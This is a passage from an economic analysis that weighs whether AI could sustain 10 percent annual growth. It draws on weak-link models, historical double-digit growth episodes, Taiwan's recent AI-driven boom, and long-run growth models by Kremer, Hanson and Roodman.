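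Other evidence is also inconclusive. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett tried to infer the elasticity from the move to remote work during the Covid pandemic. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, his optimistic value of 10 implies that a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce would raise output 300-fold, while his pessimistic value of 0.5 implies a rise of only 1.5- to 3-fold. But an accountant who works from home still does the accounts, so the move to remote work is better evidence about where people can do a task than about whether the economy can manage with less of it.

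### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how quickly machines have removed weak links in the past. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch brings no immediate gain, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people.

ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed the essential tasks in each sector and judged how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Together with official data on output, capital and labour, these estimates suggest that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower.

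Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If automation proceeded at half the rate they obtained from ChatGPT, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To project growth, they add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds:

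- **Machines improve as they have across private business.** Growth of income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant.
- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth of income per person starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. With the model's population growth of 1 percent, that means GDP growth of more than 10 percent.

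A model built to show how weak links slow growth can therefore still produce 10 percent growth within 15 years. But the faster of its two runs starts with growth well above the actual US rate, and every kind of machine would have to start improving the way computers have before the US could follow that path. Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect something in between.

Small changes in the strength of the feedback also make a large difference to the eventual growth rate. The slower run uses a strength of 0.95, where 1 is the threshold for explosive growth. The eventual growth rate is then 0.95 × 1% ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year, although the economy approaches it extremely slowly. A strength of 0.90 would give 9 percent. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In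 the slower run, nobody could distinguish these outcomes for 75 years.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links, the essential tasks that limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet long-run US growth has stayed near 2 percent (reported in Conversable Economist, 2026). *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies that AI will automate work much sooner than Jones assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Past automation cannot settle how soon this will happen, because no earlier machine could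 learn such a wide range of tasks.

### Weak links in research

Research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, from microscopes to AI. In his main example, the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would speed up by a factor of:

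(1 ÷ (1 − machines' share of spending))^2

Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending, so progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of what these inputs do, and buildings and laboratory equipment provided the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Infinitely capable machines would give a 4-fold speed-up if they took over a quarter of human research tasks, a 9-fold speed-up if they took over half, and a 225-fold speed-up if they took over 90 percent. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

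By the arithmetic in the previous section, 10 percent GDP growth through better technology alone requires TFP growth of about 6.6 percent a year, up from 1 percent now. In this model, infinitely capable machines would have to take over about 42 percent of human research tasks, across the whole range of research, to speed up progress that much. The speedup would fade as ideas became harder to find.

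The elasticity of 0.5 has some support from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found about that value in the median field. However, the study covered differences among the people on a team rather than machines. AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but a drug still needs testing in cells, animals and people. Even rapid progress in some fields may do little for GDP if the others stand still, a problem Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck".

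Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth could accelerate even if research proved disappointing, because firms could still build AI workers. Their reply is quantitative, but it depends on the cost per AI worker, which is uncertain, and on AI being able to do nearly every job. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds the difficulty that the economy still has to put new ideas into practice.

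### Spending shifts to slow-growing services

The economist William Baumol explained in 1967 why rapid progress in one industry can have less and less effect on total growth. If productivity doubles in factories but not in nursing, goods become cheaper relative to care. People don't want more goods in place of a nurse, so they spend a growing share of their money on nursing, which then makes up more of GDP. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019, and Charles Jones (2025) describes growth as limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

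Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending. Output grows by 20 percent a year in one and by 1 percent in the other, so GDP at first grows by 10.5 percent:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%

If the elasticity of substitution between the fast and slow industries' products is 0.5, the fast industry's share of spending falls to about 15 percent after ten years. GDP growth is then only 3.9 percent, even though neither industry has slowed. Workers moving to the slow industry could raise its output and delay the decline, but not prevent it.

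Health care is the obvious candidate for the slow industry. Shenk puts it at about 18 percent of US GDP. Suppose AI made everything else free but left health care unchanged, and no workers moved between industries. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between health care and everything else, output could still rise 5.6-fold, enough for about 18 years of 10 percent growth. With an elasticity of 0.3, it could rise only 2.1-fold, enough for just under eight years.

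Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include some of the fastest growth, rejects the idea that AI will never be able to perform services such as medicine. He thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will gradually master harder ones. If he is right, Baumol's effect will slow growth for a time but weaken as AI improves. His view is a forecast about AI, so calculations of spending shares can't test it.

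### Land, energy and robots

Even if AI could do all human work, production would still need land, energy and equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use only about a thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could still grow 67-fold, which would take 44 years at 10 percent a year.

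These figures show that the physical limits are far away, but not how fast people could build power stations and factories. On speed, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China's capital and output have already grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods. This is a better argument for 10 percent growth than for 30 percent, although China was adopting existing technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu also try a cruder statistical approach. World growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since early farming, and a simple rule for estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened gives a 40 percent chance that some unforeseen shortage will prevent another tenfold acceleration. The same rule gives about 32 percent for the fivefold acceleration from 2 to 10 percent. The rule uses no information about land, energy or AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves think such shortages are unlikely to prevent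 explosive growth.

Slow progress in robotics is a more immediate concern. Shenk notes that AI can pass medical licensing exams while robots still struggle to fold laundry. If physical work takes decades longer to automate than office work, the gains will arrive slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections to explosive growth. They give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years, which would fall short of explosive growth but still average about 12 percent a year.

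They reply that full automation could plausibly take up to ten billion times as much training computation as AI needs to start noticeably affecting growth. Given how fast hardware and software are improving and spending is growing, they think AI would close even that gap in 30 to 40 years at most. They add that, because of weak links, automating the same number of tasks each year would make growth slow at first and very fast as the last obstacles are removed. Automation could therefore proceed for many years before growth reached 10 percent.

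### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could restrict the training of large models, ban AI from doing certain jobs unsupervised, or use copyright law to limit its training data. In medicine, many rules already apply. Shenk describes AI that reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device approval, malpractice liability, insurance payments and state licensing boards.

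Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains from AI would be too large for governments to give up, especially when a rival country might get them instead. They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also note that from the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and England eventually repealed the bans.

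This reply is a judgement based on an imperfect analogy. England tried to stop technology from leaving, whereas a licensing board can stop people from using it at home. A hospital in Ohio that is barred from using an AI gains nothing from a Shanghai hospital's freedom to use it. Competition between countries may well keep AI development going while doctors, teachers and lawyers keep their legal protection for decades.

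Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as regulation, because firms would keep people to check its work. Suppose people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity was a third, assumptions Erdil and Besiroglu both consider pessimistic. Output could still rise eightfold if workers were free to move to the remaining tasks. That is enough for 27 years of 10 percent growth, provided firms adopt AI fast enough. If the change took 60 years, growth would average about 5.6 percent.

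Firms took decades to adopt electricity and computers, and the OECD's estimates assume that similar obstacles will slow AI. Goldman Sachs expects firms to overcome them because of the profits at stake. According to Shenk, AI may also speed up its own adoption by handling paperwork and regulatory approvals, which no earlier technology could do. That is plausible for paperwork, but an approval that requires a committee's consent or a year of patient data would still take time.

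### Services people want from other people

Computers play chess better than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. They may also prefer human teachers, therapists and priests. If so, those services will still need human workers however good AI becomes, which could hold back growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer with the weak-links formula. The table uses two of the elasticities they consider to show how much output could rise if AI did everything else at practically no cost. The last column, calculated from the same formula, shows what happens if replaced workers do not move into the human services.

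| Share of work that must stay human | Elasticity 0.71, workers move | Elasticity 0.33, workers move | Elasticity 0.33, workers do not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold |

They think a share of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of about 0.7 are realistic, which would leave room for enormous growth. Both values are judgements, even though the table is quantitative. The outcome also depends heavily on whether former drivers and accountants become teachers and carers. If they do not, output can only double in the most pessimistic case, which is less than one decade of 10 percent growth would require.

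Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that AI systems might one day own property and spend money, or that energy use and military power might grow explosively even if GDP did not. Energy use and military power are irrelevant to whether GDP can grow by 10 percent a year, and spending by AI systems would require a legal change that no government has made.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of these objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own, yet put the overall chance of such growth at only about even. They do not treat the objections as independent. An AI good enough to overcome one obstacle would probably overcome others, which makes the combined risk smaller than if the obstacles were unrelated. But a common factor can also strengthen several obstacles at once. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is as low as Jones and Tonetti assume, then unreliable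 AI, protected professions and a taste for human services would each hold growth back more than Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

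## Which economies have grown by 10 percent a year, and why?

Since 1960, dozens of economies have grown by 10 percent a year for eight years or more. Nearly all of them were poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already used, oil exporters expanding production, or countries rebuilding after a war. The United States also grew that fast in the early 1940s, when it put idle workers into arms factories. AI would have to produce such growth in an economy at the technological frontier, in peacetime and without a slump to recover from, which has never happened.

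### How often it happens

In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) searched World Bank data from 1960 to 2010 for countries whose total real GDP grew by an average of at least 10 percent a year over eight years, which more than doubles an economy. After joining overlapping periods, Werker found 33 episodes, each in a different country. The same search for average growth of 6 to 7 percent produced 148 episodes.

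Together, the 33 episodes cover about 400 country-years. That would be 4 percent of all country-years if 200 countries had reported figures for all 50 years, but many reported for fewer, so the true share is somewhat higher. Nineteen episodes lasted ten years or more, although average growth over a long episode could be slightly below 10 percent because Werker joined shorter periods together. South Korea and Ireland never qualified, and Taiwan is missing because the World Bank does not publish separate figures for it.

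These figures are for total GDP, so they include population growth. In Werker's fast-growing countries, population grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year, so 10 percent growth in total GDP meant about 7 percent per person. Populations in rich countries now grow much more slowly. If population grew by 0.5 percent a year, GDP per person would have to grow by about 9.5 percent a year for total GDP to grow by 10 percent.

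GDP per person has rarely grown by 10 percent a year for long. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) lists 28 episodes in which it grew by more than 6 percent a year for at least eight years. The fastest was in Trinidad and Tobago, at 9.8 percent a year from 2002 to 2010, and no other exceeded 9.5 percent. The data exclude Equatorial Guinea, which had an extreme oil boom, and the former Soviet republics. *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, by Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, uses data up to 2023 and identifies 134 accelerations in 110 countries. GDP per person grew by an average of 5.9 percent a year during them.

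A single year of growth above 10 percent means less than a sustained run, because it often follows a slump. Taiwan's economy grew by 10.25 percent in 2010, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), but that was a rebound from the global recession. Official annual figures for the United States begin in 1929, and growth has exceeded 10 percent in only five years since then: 1934, 1936, 1941, 1942 and 1943.

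### Catching up

The best-known fast-growing economies are in East Asia. The table gives growth in GDP per person from Pritchett and Summers, who divided each country's history at the years when its growth rate changed sharply.

| Economy | Years | Growth per person, per year | Growth in the following period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
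| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | Data end in 2010 |

These countries saved much of their income and spent it on factories, roads and housing. They could buy machines from abroad and learn from firms that already used them, so they did not have to invent most of what they built. Werker attributes Japan's growth in the 1960s to high savings, skilled workers and the adoption of technology. China also had a huge rural workforce that could move into industry. Its government replaced collective farms with household farming, gave state firms more control over their own affairs and let them deal directly with foreign companies.

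Growth of this kind uses up the gap that makes it possible. Suppose a country has a fifth of the frontier's income per person. If its income grows by 10 percent a year while the frontier's grows by 2 percent, it catches up in 21 years:

ln 5 / ln(1.10 / 1.02) ≈ 21

An economy that starts at a tenth of the frontier's income and grows by 10 percent a year would take about 30 years to catch up. In practice, growth slows well before then because wages rise, fewer workers are left to move off farms, and the easiest methods to copy are already in use. According to Global Finance, China last grew by more than 10 percent in 2010, when its income per person was still far below that of the United States.

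### Oil, recovery and war

Natural resources contributed to 17 of Werker's 33 episodes, more than any other cause. Extracted oil counts towards GDP, so a new field can raise growth even if the rest of the economy doesn't change. Oil production in the United Arab Emirates rose from 253 million barrels in 1970 to 619 million in 1975, or about 20 percent a year. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, began pumping offshore oil in December 2019, using foreign companies' equipment and expertise. Its GDP grew by more than 40 percent in 2020 and more than 60 percent in 2022.

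Such growth ends when production stops rising rapidly. Qatar's growth fell from double digits to 4.9 percent after 2011, according to Global Finance. In Gabon, GDP per person grew by 9.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1976 and then shrank by 2.7 percent a year. Some oil exporters had incomes as high as those in frontier economies while growing at these rates, but their wealth came from oil, and they still imported most of their technology.

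Nine of the episodes were at least partly recoveries from conflict. Azerbaijan's economy shrank by more than 60 percent in the early 1990s. An economy that has lost 60 percent of its output must grow to 2.5 times its reduced size to recover, which takes nearly ten years at 10 percent a year. Peace lets people return to work and reopen the roads and factories that survived, and foreign aid often pays to rebuild the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such cases from their definition of explosive growth by comparing each year's output with the highest level in any earlier year.

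The United States in the Second World War is the only large frontier economy to have grown by 10 percent a year. According to official figures, real GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943. The government ordered enormous quantities of weapons, factories hired unemployed people, and unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.9 percent in 1943. Consumer spending in 1943 was about the same as in 1941, so households gained little from the extra output. The boom ended when the supply of idle workers ran out and the war orders stopped, and GDP fell by almost 12 percent in 1946.

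US growth averaged just over 10 percent a year from 1933, the bottom of the Depression, to 1943, but about 5 percent a year from 1929, before the Depression, to 1943. A frontier economy can therefore grow by 10 percent a year for a decade if it starts with enough unused capacity. The United States doesn't have that much unused capacity today, although a large supply of AI workers might have the same effect.

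### Taiwan's AI boom

AI has already helped one rich economy, Taiwan, to grow by more than 10 percent. Its GDP grew by 8.68 percent in 2025 (Hung and Kao, *Taiwan hikes 2026 economic growth forecast to 7.7% on AI demand*, 2026), and in the first two quarters of 2026 it was 15.4 and 12.9 percent higher than a year earlier (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high*, 2026). The government's statistics office has since raised its forecast for the year to 13.28 percent, which would be the fastest growth since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). If the forecast is right, growth will have averaged about 11 percent over the two years.

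This growth comes from making the equipment that AI runs on. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan's exports of electronics and communications products rose by 63.5 percent in value, while its other exports rose by 7.4 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TIER raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.38%* (2026). The research institute behind that forecast expected household consumption to grow by only 3.7 percent.

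Taiwan is like an oil exporter whose customers suddenly want far more oil. Its growth depends on how much foreign companies spend on data centres, whether or not AI makes those companies more productive. Not every country can grow this way at once, because some have to buy the chips. The statistics office expects growth to fall to 6.5 percent in 2027. Even so, Taiwan's boom is evidence that one of the world's most complex industries can expand its output very quickly.

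### How quickly growth falls back

Fast growth rarely lasts. Of the 28 episodes of fast growth that Pritchett and Summers list, 21 had ended by the time their data did. Nineteen gave way to slower growth, and only two, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991, gave way to faster growth. The median episode lasted nine years, only one year more than the minimum their method allowed. Median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent a year, close to the world average.

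They also compared growth per person across all countries from one decade to the next. The correlation between neighbouring decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Between decades further apart it was weaker, and between the 1970s and the 2000s it was practically zero. Their results imply a simple forecasting rule:

growth next decade = world average + 0.3 × (growth this decade − world average)

If the world average is 2 percent and a country's income per person has grown by 10 percent a year, the forecast for the next decade is 4.4 percent a year. This assumes that 0.3 of the country's lead over the average persists. Booms lasted somewhat longer than slumps in the data, and using the estimate of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average raises the forecast to 5.5 percent.

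Pritchett and Summers used a version of the rule that also allowed for China's low income to forecast the country's growth from 2013 to 2023. It predicted 5.0 percent a year per person, while extending China's growth in the 2000s would have given 9.7 percent. According to China's official figures, growth was a little under 6 percent, so the rule's forecast was too low but much closer than the extrapolation.

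Pritchett and Summers were more confident that China's growth would slow than about when or why. They write that growth slows "mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." By this rule, a few years of very fast growth in one country early in an AI boom would be weak evidence about its growth over the next decade. The rule is much less useful for judging whether AI could raise growth everywhere, because it describes how countries return to the world average, and AI that sped up growth in most countries would raise that average.

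### What these cases imply for AI

China, Japan and South Korea grew at around 7 percent a year for long stretches while catching up, but such rates would be new for the world's richest economies (Harford 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). Growth in these rich economies has also been unusually steady. In an example from Pritchett and Summers, extending Denmark's growth rate of 1890 to 1916 forward from 1910 predicts its income per person in 2010 to within about 1 percent. This record is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary new technology, even an important one, will bring 10 percent growth.

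The lack of past cases of 10 percent growth in frontier economies is weaker evidence about AI that can replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that long-run growth at the frontier has been limited by how fast the human population can grow, which has rarely been more than about 3 percent a year. If they are right, past frontier economies would have grown slowly whether or not AI workers could speed up growth, so the lack of cases counts mainly against forecasts in which people remain essential to most work.

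The fast growers support Erdil and Besiroglu's point that factories and power stations can multiply at 10 percent a year. In Werker's 33 episodes, investment started at an average of 22 percent of GDP and rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year, so the effort was large but not extraordinary. Some governments, including China's, also changed how their economies worked within a few years. But most of the 33 countries did not undertake serious reforms, and on average they had weaker legal protections than countries growing by 6 to 7 percent, so their experience is a poor guide to how quickly a rich country could change its planning laws or medical licensing.

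In Asterisk, Besiroglu treats East Asia's double-digit growth as a precedent for AI. The argument could be extended to rich countries. If AI discovered better methods faster than firms could adopt them, these countries would have a backlog of methods to adopt, much as Japan had in 1959. Clancy accepts that past accelerations make another more believable, but replies that a sudden supply of intelligence did not cause any of them.

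To sustain 10 percent growth for a decade, the backlog of new methods would have to be large enough to at least double what rich countries can produce. It would probably have to be much larger, because the East Asian economies slowed long before they had closed the gap with rich countries.

It is also easier to copy a method than to be the first to use it. A Korean steelmaker in the 1970s could visit a working mill, buy the same equipment and hire engineers who had run it. A company using a method that AI has just invented would have no working example to visit and would have to find the faults itself. AI could reduce this difficulty by training staff and supervising the work, and firms can copy software at almost no cost. But a new kind of factory or medical treatment would still need physical trials.

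Catch-up countries also had help from foreign customers and investors. In Werker's episodes, exports started at about 30 percent of GDP and grew by more than 8 percent a year, while foreign companies' investment averaged about 5 percent of GDP. One rich country might find customers and investors abroad in the same way, as Taiwan has. But the rich countries as a group have no richer group to sell to or borrow from, so they would have to buy most of the additional output themselves.

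Comparing AI itself with a fast-growing country can also mislead. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an AI sector whose expected productivity rises about sevenfold in the 30 years after 2030, and compares this with rises of 8- to 13-fold in East Asian incomes over 25 to 30 years. But the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of GDP in the model, so the same proportional increase would at first add far less to total growth than an increase across a whole economy. The paper's 13-fold rise for South Korea is also about twice what Pritchett and Summers's growth rates imply.

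Catch-up growth could still matter after AI has raised growth at the frontier. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models a world in which automation becomes steadily cheaper and poorer countries follow the frontier after a fixed delay. Growth then speeds up everywhere, but later in poorer countries. The accompanying post from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving assumes that a fully automated frontier economy would eventually grow at 18 percent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's model. Because that rate is an assumption, the calculation can estimate what poorer countries would gain from such growth, but it is not evidence that the frontier would reach it.

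## Does the very long run show growth speeding up?

World output has grown much faster in the past two centuries than in any earlier period. The figures from before 1500 are too uncertain to show whether growth has been speeding up all along or rose in a few separate jumps. This matters for forecasts about AI because growth that kept speeding up would eventually pass 10 percent a year, while a few past jumps would show only that growth rates can change.

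### Where the figures come from

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) assembles estimates of population and gross world product, mostly by earlier scholars. The growth rates below are calculated from those estimates.

| Period | World output growth per year | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.06% |
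| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 1.5% |

Output grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year from the year 1 to 1700. Most of the growth until 1820 came from rising population.

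Nobody knows those numbers well. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that most estimates are educated guesses, many of them older guesses with small changes. Roodman and many others rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their figure for the time before farming partly on the density of modern gorilla populations. They joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, has an estimated margin of error of 25 percent for 1700 and 75 percent for the year 1.

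Incomes are even harder to estimate. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates most later work uses, put income per person close to subsistence before 1500. Roodman takes $400 a year, in 1990 prices, as the subsistence level for 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that incomes rose and fell with population. The economist Brad DeLong noticed that from the early 19th century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used that link to estimate incomes back to one million BCE. Roodman objects that the link comes from a time when people were escaping the limits of their food supply and may not hold for the millennia when those limits applied. Maddison's and DeLong's estimates can disagree even about whether incomes rose or fell. Between the years 1 and 1000, Maddison has income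 falling slightly, from $467 to $453, while DeLong's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

The speed-up after 1700 nevertheless looks real. Even if output in the year 1 was 75 percent lower than Roodman's figure, growth from then until 1700 averaged less than 0.2 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent over the next 120 years. Benjamin Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* cites an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that needs hardly any ancient data. People cannot survive below some minimum income. World income per person was about $700 in 1820, so if it had been growing by 2 percent a year, it would have been below that minimum as recently as 1790.

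### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for accelerating growth. In a simple version of his model, people work a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × P^0.7

Y is output, A is technology and P is population. Output per person is then A ÷ P^0.3. Kremer assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until output per person is back at subsistence. If technology improves by 1 percent, the land can therefore support about 3.3 percent more people, because 1 ÷ 0.3 is about 3.3:

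growth of P = growth of A ÷ 0.3

Anyone may have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Twice as many people therefore produce ideas twice as fast, so technology grows at a rate g × P, where g is a constant. Substituting this into the line above gives:

growth of P = (g ÷ 0.3) × P

In this equation, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output per person is fixed, so output doubles at the same pace. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. All the doublings after the first take another 1,000 years in total, at which point the equation gives an infinite population.

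A more general form lets the data decide how strongly size affects growth:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is one, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the simple model. With any value above zero, the model reaches infinity in a finite time. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B for population were between 1.0 and 1.2.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve that matched two thousand years of population estimates well and implied that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population stopped following the curve decades before that date. Its growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 1 percent by 2019, as people grew richer and had fewer children.

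### Separate phases

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides history into phases, each with its own steady growth rate. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) uses DeLong's output figures with different estimates for the earliest populations. The doubling times below come from an earlier version of the paper that he began in 1998 and revised in May 2000.

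| Phase | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculated that if the next phase brings a similar jump, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. The final version of the paper gives a doubling time in days. The date of the jump is much less certain. Hanson's preferred model gave dates from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on which feature of past phases he assumed would repeat.

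The phase model fits the data closely, with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of Kremer's type. But it has more numbers to adjust, and its forecast of the next jump is based on two or three earlier jumps. When Hanson used data up to 1900 to forecast the 20th century, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold, but it grew 37-fold.

Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years implies that growth would eventually exceed 10 percent a year even without a new phase. Hanson says the world is still moving slowly from farming's growth rate to industry's. His model puts the midpoint of that transition in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year by then. In Roodman's figures, growth averaged 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's preferred series, which Hanson used, adds about 0.7 points a year for better and more varied products,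 but the resulting 4.4 percent is still below 5.5 percent. A simpler version of Hanson's model, which adds four phases together, has a final doubling time of 15 years, or growth of 4.7 percent a year. Both versions fit the history up to 2000 about equally well, so that history is poor evidence that industry alone would bring 10 percent growth.

### One accelerating process with random shocks

Roodman added random shocks to the equation with B, such as a plague or an early invention, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Using data going back to 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which the model reaches infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data moved that date to between 2041 and 2073, while raising or lowering the ancient figures by their margins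 of error moved it only to 2043 or 2050.

Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman does not predict that it will. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests. In a related simulation in which production used up natural resources, the explosion in output turned into a collapse.

The recent slowdown is a serious problem for the model. The next table compares actual growth with the growth that Roodman's equation implies without random shocks.

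| Year | Growth implied by the equation | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.9% (1950–1973) |
| 1973 | 3.1% | 3.1% (1973–2000) |
| 2000 | 5.0% | 3.7% (2000–2019) |
| 2019 | 7.4% | 2.9% (2019 alone) |

Growth was much faster than the equation predicted after the Second World War and has since become slower than predicted. Roodman found the same pattern when he ranked each observation within the range his model had predicted. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 ranked progressively higher, and those after 1960 steadily lower. Random shocks should not come in long runs like this, so he concludes that the model leaves much out.

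The model has no mechanism for a lasting slowdown, so it explains the weak growth since 1960 as a run of bad luck. On the curve that reaches infinity in 2047, growth passes 10 percent a year around 2028 and 30 percent around 2040. The world economy's actual growth in 2019 was less than half the rate on that curve.

### Why the feedback may have stopped

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy suggests that the model leaves out a change in how income affects family size. For most of history, ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output no longer led to a larger population, and without that link the feedback was too weak to keep speeding up growth. Income growth at the frontier has been steady since about 1900.

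The timing fits the world fairly well too. Births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, and world output growth peaked in between. The United States fits less well, because its population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, according to Roodman, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Davidson attributes this to exponential growth in the number of researchers, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find. As population growth slows further, he expects the number of researchers to grow more slowly and economic growth to weaken.

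AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, because output could pay for more AI workers as it once fed more people. Davidson concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century. He also argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration, particularly since economists have struggled to explain steady growth without assuming it.

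The historical evidence makes it plausible that growth accelerates when higher output can be used to increase whatever produces ideas. But this argument also depends on AI being able to take the place of people in that loop, and we can't learn that from the history of population.

### Multiplying growth or adding to it

Davidson points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, rejects this use of ratios. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points hardly depends on the ancient figure. Jones therefore argues that history shows growth can rise by about 3 points but offers no example of a rise close to 30.

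Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have argued that growth had never risen by more than 0.3 percentage points, so 3 percent was out of the question. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the economy, which would rule out the very low figures that make the ratio meaningless. He conceded that the exact ratio was unreliable and said he now put less weight on it.

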